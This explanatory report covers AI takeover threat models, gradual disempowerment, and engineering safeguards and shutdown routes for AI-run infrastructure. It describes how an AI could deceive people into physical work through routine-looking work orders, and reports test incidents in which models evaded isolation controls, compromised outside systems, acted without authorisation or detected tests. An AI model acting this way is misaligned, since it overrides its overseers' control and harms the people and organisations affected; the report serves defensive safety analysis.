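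Other writers discuss what would follow if Cotra is right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an economy that could grow without more human workers, because AI and dexterous robots would extract materials, make parts, assemble more robots and build power plants and chip factories. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that enough AIs of roughly human ability could defeat humanity by outnumbering people and commanding more resources.

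*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers machine industry in space, in a scenario that would take decades or a century. Its point that dependence on human-controlled resources can decline in stages is also useful for understanding infrastructure on Earth. A site that needs a technician twice a year depends less on people than one that needs fifty staff every day, though both would eventually stop without them.

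### Why needing people may not be much protection

An AI system that needs people may not need their informed consent. Cotra notes that AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing some people into building what the AIs need. They might also keep control of the world while still relying on people for physical work. AI systems' dependence on people therefore protects better against extinction, which would leave nobody to maintain the machines, than against other kinds of takeover.

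An AI system with an income could pay contractors for help, as well as paying its cloud bills. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines an agent that earns enough from paid digital work to cover its own computing costs, without a human sponsor. The definition describes something developers could build, but is not evidence that such an agent is running.

Deception may be easier than bribery, because the person helping has nothing to report. Suppose a system needs one physical job done and approaches people one at a time. Each person does the job with probability *p*, reports the request to someone who can intervene with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. The chance that the job gets done before anyone reports it is:

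> *p* / (*p* + *r*)

An AI system could ask people one at a time to do something for it. If it openly offers money for something suspicious, perhaps 1% would accept and 10% would report it, which gives the system a 9% chance that someone accepts before anyone reports it. If the request looks like a routine work order, perhaps 95% would carry it out and 0.5% would query it, and the chance that someone carries it out before anyone queries it is above 99%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the cases does not depend on their exact values.

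Remotely run sites already send contractors such orders, and a contractor who arrives at an empty building has no one to ask about them. Lee can imagine an AI model directing people on a much larger scale, through cameras and earpieces, and thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people. He doubts that people would put up with it and thinks it would take tens of millions of them.

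Specialists who are hard to replace are a better safeguard. If a system needed the knowing help of five particular engineers, and each independently had a 10% chance of agreeing, all five would agree one time in 100,000. Chip-making still relies on many such specialists, but almost anyone can replace a fan. Cotra therefore wants researchers to track how many people the AI industry needs. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could matter a great deal.

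### Handing over control without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system ever seizes it. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to what people want. The effects can reinforce each other. For example, a company that no longer needs many employees can use its wealth to change the laws that protect workers.

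This is the dependence argument applied to a whole society, and it doesn't require a misaligned AI system. The outcome depends on whether law and ownership can protect people who have lost their bargaining power. Pensioners keep their incomes although no employer needs them, because voters and courts uphold their claims. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that this protection could weaken too, since governments would also need people less. *The Loss of Control Playbook* leaves human disempowerment off its scale because the nature of disempowerment is uncertain, so a society could move far in this direction without being classed as even a "deviation".

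*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that AI's capabilities matter less than the abilities people have lost, and that people can lose control of a system even if AI doesn't gain it. The three Ukrainian electricity distributors restored power in 2015 because their crews could go to the substations and close the breakers by hand. A distributor that no longer had those skills and manual controls would have lost control of its network to a fairly ordinary attack or a software fault.

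Gradual disempowerment is hard to test because each step looks reasonable. Hyperion's small planned staff will have less leverage over the site than a larger workforce would, but nobody would call that a loss of control. Evidence for the theory would have to show that institutions became less responsive as they needed fewer people, after accounting for other changes at the same time.

### Limits on deployment

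Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are much less worried about a takeover. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws adapt slowly and safety-critical fields are especially cautious. They argue that an AI system gains power over something important only if people grant it, usually after the system has proved reliable in less important work. A system that badly misread its instructions would therefore fail long before anyone trusted it with a power station. They also expect more human work to consist of controlling AI through monitoring, audits, fail-safes and restricted permissions.

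Data-centre operators mostly behave as this theory predicts. Most would not let AI adjust setpoints, and Google had its cooling system only make recommendations before giving it direct control. In each case, people decided how much authority the software should have.

The theory fits less well where nobody makes that decision. PocketOS's agent came across its access token, and Kiro inherited an engineer's permissions, so neither had earned its authority by proving reliable. A good record may also be weaker evidence of reliability than it used to be. Models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, according to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and they can behave differently when they do.

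Apollo Research agrees that deployment is the most practical thing to control at present, and recommends limiting where AI systems work and what tools and permissions they have. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, it expects economic and strategic pressure to weaken those limits. It argues that unless people manage that pressure carefully, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one advanced system has enough capability, access and permission for a single malfunction to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Even an ordinary bug, with no misalignment, could be enough.

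The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wants to keep autonomous AI out of the riskiest uses, such as energy and water, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. That would preserve the check however the models turned out, but operators would give up savings like those at Google.

Surveys of operators could eventually show whose expectation is more accurate, but the evidence so far is mixed. In 2026, operators became slightly more willing to hand over control for some decisions and slightly less willing for others.

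### Models that entered real systems during tests

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI concluded that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

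Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found that three models had compromised systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The company later added a fourth incident. In all four cases the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged in September that the behaviour was misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It did not find that the models had tried to conceal what they did, and a wider search found no other cases as serious.

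The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August. Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a faulty connection cannot explain the incident.

These incidents are evidence that models will sometimes cross a boundary while pursuing a task, and that the boundary may be weaker than its builders think. They do not show that a model can take control of physical plant. The tests gave the models cybersecurity tasks with the usual safeguards off, and the companies describe unauthorised access to computer systems. To control a power station or a cooling plant, a model would also have to reach the operational technology, understand the process, get past local controllers and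 any independent safety system, and keep its access while engineers tried to remove it. The developers could still end the tests and study the records, so on Apollo's scale the incidents are deviations. OpenAI's case comes closest to the active kind, because its models defeated controls meant to contain them.

The simulation is the detail most relevant to remotely run sites, because developers often let agents practise on a copy of a system before using the real one, as InfraMind did with data-centre software and Yokogawa did with its gas-plant controllers. Agents may not take more care once they are connected to real equipment. Anthropic's models carried on despite signs that their targets were real, and the agents in Ji and colleagues' tests acted almost as often on shared or production systems as on others. Neither result comes from a physical plant. The nearest test is Joo and Kim's,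 in which safety software had to block many of the agents' commands to real equipment.

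## Engineering safeguards that do not rely on someone watching

Joo and Kim's safety software blocked 25 of the agents' commands without anyone having to notice them first. Chemical plants have used automatic barriers for decades, because some reactions run out of control faster than an operator can work out what is happening. Plant engineers put several barriers between an ordinary fault and an accident, then estimate how often all of them would fail at once, a method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA). According to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, a book on the method appeared in 2001.

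### Four layers and their arithmetic

Suppose a tank holds flammable liquid and must not burst. A typical plant has four layers of protection:

1. The normal controller holds the liquid at its setpoint.
2. If the level climbs too high, an alarm sounds and an operator closes the inlet.
3. If the operator doesn't, an independent safety system closes a separate valve, using its own sensor and logic.
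4. If the pressure still rises, a relief valve opens. A spring holds it shut until the pressure is strong enough to push it open, so it needs no electricity, software or person.

The expected number of accidents a year is:

> *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

Here *f* is how many times a year the normal controller fails dangerously, and each *p* is the chance that one of the other layers fails when it is needed. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, lets companies claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, or about one every 11 years. The HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed control room will fail to act correctly 1 time in 10, or 1 time in 100 at best.

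The table uses a controller that fails once in 10 years, an operator who fails 1 time in 10 and a safety system that fails 1 time in 100.

| Arrangement | Sum | Accident about once in | The same, with a relief valve that fails 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, operator and safety system | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 10,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
| No operator | 0.1 × 0.01 | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
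| No operator, and the AI that controls the plant can alter the safety system | 0.1 | 10 years | 1,000 years |

Removing the operator makes accidents ten times as frequent. Letting the AI alter the safety system makes them a further hundred times as frequent, even though all the equipment is still there. The last row is the worst case, in which whatever makes the AI fail also leads it to disable the safety system.

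The relief valve remains useful in every row because no command can reach it, but it protects only against high pressure. Fuses work similarly in a data centre, as do the circuits that cut a processor's power when it overheats.

A safety system fails as rarely as 1 time in 100 only if somebody tests it, because a fault such as a valve rusted open can go unnoticed until the valve has to close. The average chance that a valve fails when needed is about half its yearly failure rate multiplied by the years between tests. For a valve that sticks once in 50 years, that is 1% with a test every year and 5% with a test every five years. In the plant with no operator, testing every five years instead of every year would increase accidents from once in 1,000 years to once in 200. The HSE wants tests to cover the whole system from sensor to valve, because valves and other moving parts are often the least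 reliable part. At an unstaffed site such a test usually requires a visit, so a company that cuts back on visits may weaken its safety system without noticing.

### Why independence counts for more than quality

As with spare pumps, multiplying the numbers is valid only if each layer fails for its own reasons. If a fraction *s* of the controller's failures also disable the safety system, which otherwise fails with probability *q*, the number of accidents a year becomes:

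> *f* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*)

| Controller fails | Share of those failures that disable the safety system | Safety system otherwise fails | Accident about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | None | 1 time in 100 | 1,000 years |
| Once in 10 years | 10% | 1 time in 100 | 92 years |
| Once in 10 years | 10% | 1 time in 1,000 | 99 years |
| Once in 10 years | 1% | 1 time in 100 | 500 years |
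| Once in 100 years | All | Any | 100 years |

With a 10% overlap, a safety system ten times as reliable adds only seven years between accidents. Cutting the overlap to 1% instead adds about 400 years. In the last row, which matters most for AI, a controller that fails only once in 100 years but can alter its own safety system causes ten times as many accidents as an ordinary controller with a separate safety system.

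Process engineers count a safeguard in their calculations only if it is independent of the equipment that failed. *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) works through the case of a pressure vessel that can overfill when its level controller fails. The calculation excludes the high-level alarm because it uses the same instrument, and a second control loop that could vent the pressure because it runs in the same control system. It includes only the relief valve and a 1 in 10 chance that somebody is close enough to be killed. With the risk of human error during start-up added, someone would be killed about once in 8,300 years. The company's target is once in a million years, so it needs an extra safety system that fails no more than 1 time in 120.

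Beedle notes that engineers call allowances such as the one for whether anyone is nearby "lucky factors", because they do nothing to prevent the fire. In an empty building this factor falls almost to zero, so a calculation that counts only workers' deaths would rate the site as very safe, even though the equipment would burn just as often and customers would lose their service.

Beedle also thinks the strict rules can waste money. If each of 200 control loops at a large plant really failed dangerously once in 10 years, the plant would have a dangerous failure every couple of weeks, which does not match experience. Beedle would give some credit to the second control loop if it ran on separate electronics. That is reasonable for electronic faults, but if one AI model chose the setpoints for both loops, they would share a cause of failure even on separate electronics.

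The HSE applies independence to power supplies, cable routes, maintenance procedures and staff. It also warns that identical processors checking each other are extremely vulnerable to common faults, and the same reasoning applies to two copies of an AI model. The HSE wrote its guidance before modern machine learning, but it already treated a learning system in direct control of a process as novel and asked for an assessment of the risks.

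### Limits the model cannot change

Safety software like Joo and Kim's only compares commands with fixed limits, without evaluating the AI's reasoning, so engineers can test the software thoroughly.

The limits are only as secure as the device that stores them. In 2026 hackers linked to Iran disrupted industrial controllers in several sectors in the United States and tampered with the data on operators' screens. *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by July US agencies were advising companies on how to detect malicious changes to the code inside controllers. An AI agent with the same access could also rewrite a limit.

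Hardware can block that route. CISA recommends turning the physical mode switch on Rockwell Automation controllers to "run", according to Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems*. In that position, the controller does not accept new programs sent over the network. But someone then has to visit the site and turn the switch before every legitimate update, so changing one limit at 20 empty sites would take 20 visits.

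Limits on single commands also don't prevent harm that builds up over time. If a chiller's setpoint may be anywhere from 40 to 52°F, an AI system could wear the machine out by swinging between the two every five minutes without breaking the limit. Joo and Kim's software also capped the size of each step and the total change, which would prevent this. But someone has to think of such rules in advance, and the right limit can depend on the state of the plant. Water at 52°F may be harmless when every chiller works but leave no reserve when half are down.

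### A simpler controller in reserve

Plants with an AI controller usually keep the older rule-based one as a backup. Software monitors for signs of trouble and returns control to the older controller if it finds any, as in the BCOOLER trial and DeepMind's system at Google. The rule-based controller may waste energy, but engineers know how it behaves.

The handover has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. If the worst fault makes the temperature rise by *g* degrees a minute, and the backup needs *d* minutes to take effect, the software has to switch no later than:

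> *T*ₘₐₓ − *g* × *d*

Suppose the chilled water must stay below 12°C, a fault could warm it by 0.2 degrees a minute, and the backup needs 10 minutes to bring a spare chiller into use. The software then has to switch to the backup at 10°C. An AI controller that saves energy by running at 11°C is too close to the limit for the backup to take over in time. Engineers should therefore set the switching point first and let the AI optimise below it.

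The switch can also fail if the monitoring software reads the same faulty sensor as the AI, and a backup controller cannot open a jammed valve. The backup's rules can also go out of date. After two years under AI control, a plant may have new pumps that nobody has tuned the rules for. In the BCOOLER trial, the two controllers ran on alternate days, so the team had regular evidence that the rules still worked. Running on the backup for one day a month would give up less of the energy savings, about 3%.

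### Safe states

Many safety valves need power to stay open, and a spring closes them when the power or the signal fails. The HSE calls this the fail-safe principle. The valve closes whether a cable is cut, a computer crashes or an attacker severs the connection.

This works best for what the HSE calls passive protection, such as isolating a tank or removing power. Active protection, such as emergency cooling, has to keep something running, and the same accident may have cut off the electricity and water it needs. In a data hall, switching off the computers is passive, but keeping them running safely requires cooling, which is active.

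A safe state for one system can be dangerous for another. In July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid to protect themselves, and this disturbed the grid. A water utility or a hospital's power supply cannot safely shut down, so engineers have to design a reduced service for it to fall back on, such as pumps that hold a fixed speed.

The HSE says a safety system should not normally reset itself after shutting something down, because the cause may still be present. Staff on site can go and check, but an unstaffed site stays off until a technician arrives, unless the company allows a remote reset, which an attacker or a faulty agent might also use. The HSE wants companies to control who may override a safety system, and to record and review each override.

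AI agents need an equivalent of the spring-loaded valve. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries recommend that agents stop by default when they are uncertain and refer the matter to a person. Stopping protects the equipment while the agent waits. But if hundreds of agents meet the same problem, the people answering them face a backlog like the one Waymo had in San Francisco.

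### Narrow permissions and second approvals

The six agencies, which include CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, emphasise permissions most. They want each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. An agent should get temporary credentials for powerful actions, and the system should check its authority at every request instead of once at start-up. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions or write to their own logs.

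In one of their invented examples, a company lets an agent install security updates and, for convenience, gives it permission to write to any file. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, erasing the evidence of what the employee has been doing. Training the agent to refuse might work most of the time, but an agent that could write only to the folders it updates would have been unable to delete the logs even if it had tried.

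For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree. For high-stakes actions, a person has to approve as well. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

Approval by two agents may be less reliable than it looks. If each of two reviewers misses 1 bad change in 10, and they miss different ones at random, both will miss 1 in 100. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, both will miss about 1 in 19. Two agents that run on the same model probably share many blind spots. Two people can have a similar problem if each assumes that the other has checked.

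Approval is most valuable for actions that nobody can undo. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a case, first reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. Nobody was hurt, but if an assistant deleted a database, a remote operator who checked the log the next morning would also be too late to stop it.

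Small night crews make two-person approval hard, because the second person may be asleep or in another country. In the earlier example of a 10-megawatt hall, the cooling margin lasted seven minutes, which may not be long enough to reach them. A good rule would therefore let one person, or the automation alone, move equipment towards a safe state, but require two people to agree before equipment is restarted, a limit is widened or a safety system is bypassed.

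### Widening autonomy in stages

An operator can start an AI system with little authority and extend it as evidence builds. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended in July that organisations begin with well-defined, lower-risk uses before they expand an agent's permissions. The six agencies also say that operators should be ready to reduce autonomy after a failure.

The length of such a trial limits what it can establish. After *n* independent tests without a failure, an operator can be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below about 3/*n*. BCOOLER made 288 decisions a day, so ten or eleven days without a bad one would have shown, with that confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 were bad. To show with the same confidence that a controller fails dangerously less than once in 10 years, an operator would need to run it for about 30 years without such a failure.

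Thirty sites could supply that in one year, but only if they fail independently. If they all run the same model through the same mild year, their record is little evidence of how they would perform in the next heatwave. Staged trials are therefore good at finding frequent mistakes, but an operator has to rely on the independent layers to guard against rare ones.

Each stage also takes some work away from people, so a company that moves slowly and carefully to full autonomy can still end up with nobody able to run the plant by hand.

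### Running by hand, and practising it

Manual fallback is the safeguard that small crews find hardest to maintain. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* advises operators to maintain the ability to run their systems manually, and to test backups and standby equipment routinely. In May 2026, CISA's CI Fortify programme added that operators should be able to run safely while cut off from other networks "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

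The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a detailed method in July, with international partners. It describes how an imaginary electricity company would cut itself off as a threat grew:

1. Stop staff who work remotely from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop remote access from within the company's own buildings.
3. Cut every link between the office networks and the control systems.
4. Cut the less important links to other operators' control systems.
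5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company should decide in advance what would trigger each step of the plan, and keep a paper copy. Only the most critical network should be able to control batteries, generators and cooling, so that an intruder in the office network cannot switch them off.

Isolating a remotely run site can cut off its operators as well as the attacker. A company like EdgeConneX, whose single control centre could operate generators across the country, would have to include that centre and its connections among its vital systems. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that full isolation may be impossible where sites are far apart, and recommends dedicated fibre or, failing that, strong encryption on shared lines. In case those connections fail, each site needs local automation that can keep it in a safe state until someone arrives.

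Isolated systems miss security updates, and staff have to carry data in on portable drives that may be infected. In a widespread crisis, many operators would also compete for the same fuel deliveries and specialist contractors.

A plan that nobody has practised may fail at the first step, but practising on live equipment can itself cause outages. Suppose a cooling failure that needs manual restarts happens once in 10 years, and drills raise the crew's chance of restarting in time from 50% to 90%. The drills would then prevent one outage every 25 years. If the site holds ten drills a year and each has a 1 in 500 chance of causing an outage, the drills would cause one every 50 years and be worth holding. If the chance were 1 in 200, they would cause one every 20 years and do more harm than good.

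Operators can lower that risk by practising in cool weather, at times when the computers are lightly loaded, or with one chiller at a time. But the Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may not reveal what they depend on. During its 2025 outage, AWS found that some of its repair tools depended on the database it was trying to repair.

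### The joint guidance of December 2025 and what followed

The most specific official advice on AI in control systems is the guidance that CISA published in December 2025 with Australia's cyber security centre and seven partner bodies. It sets out four principles:

1. Understand the particular risks of AI, and teach staff about them.
2. Check whether AI is the right tool for the job, and deal with the risks to data and from suppliers.
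3. Set up clear responsibility for AI systems, and test them continually.
4. Build in human oversight and failsafes.

The agencies are firmest about language models, which can produce plausible but false information and which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. This does not rule out a language model that proposes setpoints, as in Joo and Kim's experiment, if separate software makes the safety decision. But the agencies also want operators to limit active control by any AI without a person involved, partly because a problem can grow before operators notice it.

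One-way data flows are a preferred safeguard. The plant sends its readings to the AI system, which has no standing connection back to it, so an attacker who takes over the AI has no route to the pumps. Some operators enforce this with a data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that a badly installed diode can break communications that expect a reply.

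A one-way flow suits an AI system that forecasts maintenance or gives advice, but it cannot work for a controller like BCOOLER, which had to send commands every few minutes. An operator who wants this kind of control has to run the AI inside the plant's own network or accept a two-way connection, which makes the fixed limits and the independent safety system much more important. CISA and its partners suggest asking suppliers whether a product can run on site without constant internet access, and whether the operator can turn off its AI features.

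The agencies tell operators to make sure any process that uses AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set the performance level below which this happens, and add AI failure to their existing emergency plans.

To address the loss of manual skill, the agencies say staff should be trained to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. At an unstaffed site nobody can hear a failing bearing or smell hot insulation, so the company has to install instruments to detect these signs. The agencies add that keeping operators involved in decisions also keeps them trained for emergencies, which is a reason not to automate every decision a machine could make.

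All of the guidance is voluntary, and later documents have added to it without replacing it. In April 2026, CISA and other US departments explained how to apply "zero trust" to operational technology (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*). Zero trust means assuming an intruder may already be inside the network and continually checking every user and device. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the National Security Agency gave similar advice to owners of defence systems in the autumn.

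The six agencies' May guidance on agents is stricter than the December document in one respect. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency. That would rule out most of the work on live systems that cloud companies already give agents.

*Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reports that government auditors found US federal agencies had not met mandatory security requirements for operational technology. A coalition now wants CISA to issue a binding directive. Private companies may do better because outages cost them money, but following voluntary advice that needs extra staff and site visits would reduce the savings that led them to automate.

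### What the safeguards cost

Every automatic shutdown system sometimes shuts down a healthy plant. Suppose an AI model judges every five minutes whether a plant is in danger, and wrongly reports danger in 1 of every 10,000 judgements when the plant is safe. At about 105,000 judgements a year, it would shut down the plant needlessly about ten times a year. If a real danger came once in 10 years, there would be about 105 needless shutdowns for each necessary one, and somebody would probably turn the system off. For this reason, CISA and its partners advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

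Simple sensors can be much more reliable when their readings are combined by voting. In the table, each sensor has a 2% chance of falsely reporting danger in a safe plant and a 2% chance of missing a real danger, and the sensors fail independently.

| Rule for shutting down | False shutdown | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 2% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |

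The HSE gives two-out-of-three voting as an example of protection against random faults. It needs three sensors instead of one, and the benefit shrinks if all three share a fault, for instance because a technician calibrated them with the same faulty instrument.

The lost savings are easier to estimate. If a cooling plant draws 2 megawatts, a 10% saving at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour is worth about $140,000 a year. Giving up half of that to keep a temperature reserve costs $70,000 a year. The reserve is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a $10 million outage by more than 0.7 percentage points. That seems an easy choice for a large AI data centre, although the operator pays for the extra electricity every month and may never have an outage.

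False shutdowns would do far more harm in a national system. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that by 2028 misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Its example is a grid model that misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off power to whole regions. The announcement gives no probability or method, and Gartner sells advice on managing this kind of risk, so the forecast is little more than an informed opinion.

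Gartner mainly recommends a secure override, or "kill switch", that only authorised operators can use. In its example, an override could stop the model from cutting off more regions, but only if somebody recognised the error within minutes and knew how to run the grid without the model. An override for an AI controller is a useful extra layer, but the independent safety system needs separate controls so that an intruder cannot use one override to switch off both.

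## How an AI system or a site can be shut down

Gartner's kill switch would stop one AI model at one utility. People might also need to stop something smaller, such as a single agent, or something much larger, such as a campus with its own power station. Different people control the switch in each case, and different things can keep the system running after they use it. The times below are approximate and are measured from the decision to act.

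| What stops | Who can stop it | How long it takes | What can keep it running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI agent | The organisation that runs it | Seconds to an hour | Passwords that still work, software that restarts it |
| A model's service | The developer and the cloud companies that host it | Minutes to hours | Copies on other people's computers |
| One data hall | Site staff or a remote operations centre | Seconds to minutes | Nobody on site, a blocked remote connection |
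| A whole site | The operator, or the utility for grid power only | Seconds for the grid, hours or days for the rest | Batteries, generators, an on-site power station |
| A satellite | Its operator, by radio | Seconds to hours | Sunlight, and no way to reach it |

A government usually has none of these switches itself and has to order somebody else to act.

### One agent

Ending an agent's program may stop it only briefly, because a cloud controller will start another copy if the system's desired state still includes one. Engineers have to change the desired state, cancel any jobs the agent has scheduled and revoke its passwords and access tokens. Revoking these credentials first also cuts off access for copies that nobody knows about, although some tokens keep working until they expire, often after an hour.

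The number of actions an agent takes before it stops is:

> *r* × (*t*ₙ + *t*ₛ)

Here *r* is the number of actions a minute, *t*ₙ is how long people take to notice the problem and *t*ₛ is how long they take to stop the agent. At 10 actions a minute, an agent that staff notice after 20 minutes and stop 5 minutes later takes 250 actions. Halving *t*ₛ would prevent only 25 of them, so faster detection would help more than a faster switch. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice.

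Many organisations might not be able to stop an AI agent even if they noticed a problem in time. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the data-security company Kiteworks, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks had forecast 60%.

### A model's service

Most people use powerful AI models over the internet, and the models run on computers owned by the developer or a cloud company. The developer can cut off every customer by stopping inference, the process of running the model to answer requests. If several cloud companies host the model, each of them has to stop it too.

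The developer has no such control over a model whose files anyone can download, or over a stolen copy. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." That is true of AI in general, but the largest models need racks of specialised chips, so there are fewer places to search.

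### A hall or a whole site

Opening a breaker between a data centre's batteries and its racks stops the computers at once, which is how an emergency power-off button usually works. If somebody opens a breaker on the grid side instead, backup power takes over, as it did in Virginia in July 2026.

A site that a utility disconnects can therefore keep running until its generators run out of fuel. Diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site would use about 7,000 gallons an hour, close to a full tanker. If its tanks held a day's fuel, it would need a tanker about every hour from the next day on, and police could easily stop those at the gate. A site with its own gas-fired power station gets its fuel by pipeline, so somebody would also have to close the pipeline valve.

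The quickest way to stop a site that does not respond to shutdown commands is to send someone to open the right breaker. If the site is unstaffed, that person must first drive there and get past locks that may depend on the site's own software. An operator can shorten this delay by installing a remotely controlled breaker on a separate connection that the site's AI systems cannot reach. But an attacker who found that connection could use it to cut the building's power.

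Texas's Senate Bill 6 gave utilities clearer powers over large users in 2025. A site of 75 megawatts or more that connects after the end of that year must have equipment that lets the utility cut its supply when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders blackouts in an emergency, with exceptions for critical users. ERCOT can also require large sites with enough backup generation to switch to it or use less power when supplies run short. Legislators wrote the law to protect the grid, and it offers little help in stopping an AI system because a data centre that complies by starting its generators keeps computing. However, new sites will have the disconnecting equipment, which a later law could use for other purposes.

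### Data centres in orbit

Several companies propose to put data centres in orbit, where no technician can go. The American start-up Starcloud launched a test satellite carrying an Nvidia AI chip in November 2025. Google plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Some orbits are in sunlight almost all the time, so solar panels could power the computers without a grid, a pipeline or fuel deliveries.

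The operator of such a satellite would have to switch it off by radio. A satellite in a low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, and a single ground station can reach it for only about ten minutes per pass. Because the Earth turns underneath, the next chance may be hours away unless other satellites relay the command. If the receiver fails or an intruder takes control, nobody can cut the power by hand. The authorities could stop ground stations from exchanging data with the satellite, which would make it useless to customers, but its computers would keep running until they failed or the satellite fell out of orbit, possibly years later.

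A timer would be more dependable. Many spacecraft already switch to a safe state if they receive no signal from the ground for a set period. An orbital data centre could similarly cut power to its computers unless it regularly received a signed message renewing its permission to run. If the operator sends a renewal every hour and 1 in 100 fails to arrive, a timer that acts after one missed renewal would shut down a healthy satellite's computers about 88 times a year. Waiting for two missed renewals in a row would reduce that to slightly less than once a year, and waiting for three to about once in 114 years. With a three-renewal limit, the operator could shut down the computers within about three hours by no longer sending renewals. The shutdown rates assume that messages fail independently, which would not hold in a solar storm. The same kind of timer would suit an unstaffed building on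 Earth, provided that the AI system could neither change the timer nor sign the renewals.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide because of a US government order. The two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

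| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern | The government's order arrives, and Anthropic announces it is withdrawing both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for about 19 days. In a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Anthropic decided to cut off everyone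 to comply.

The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic's later tests, which were not independent, found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that Democratic Senator Mark Kelly agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

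Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a review of the risk that the models would be diverted, but did not identify which change had led to the decision to lift the controls.

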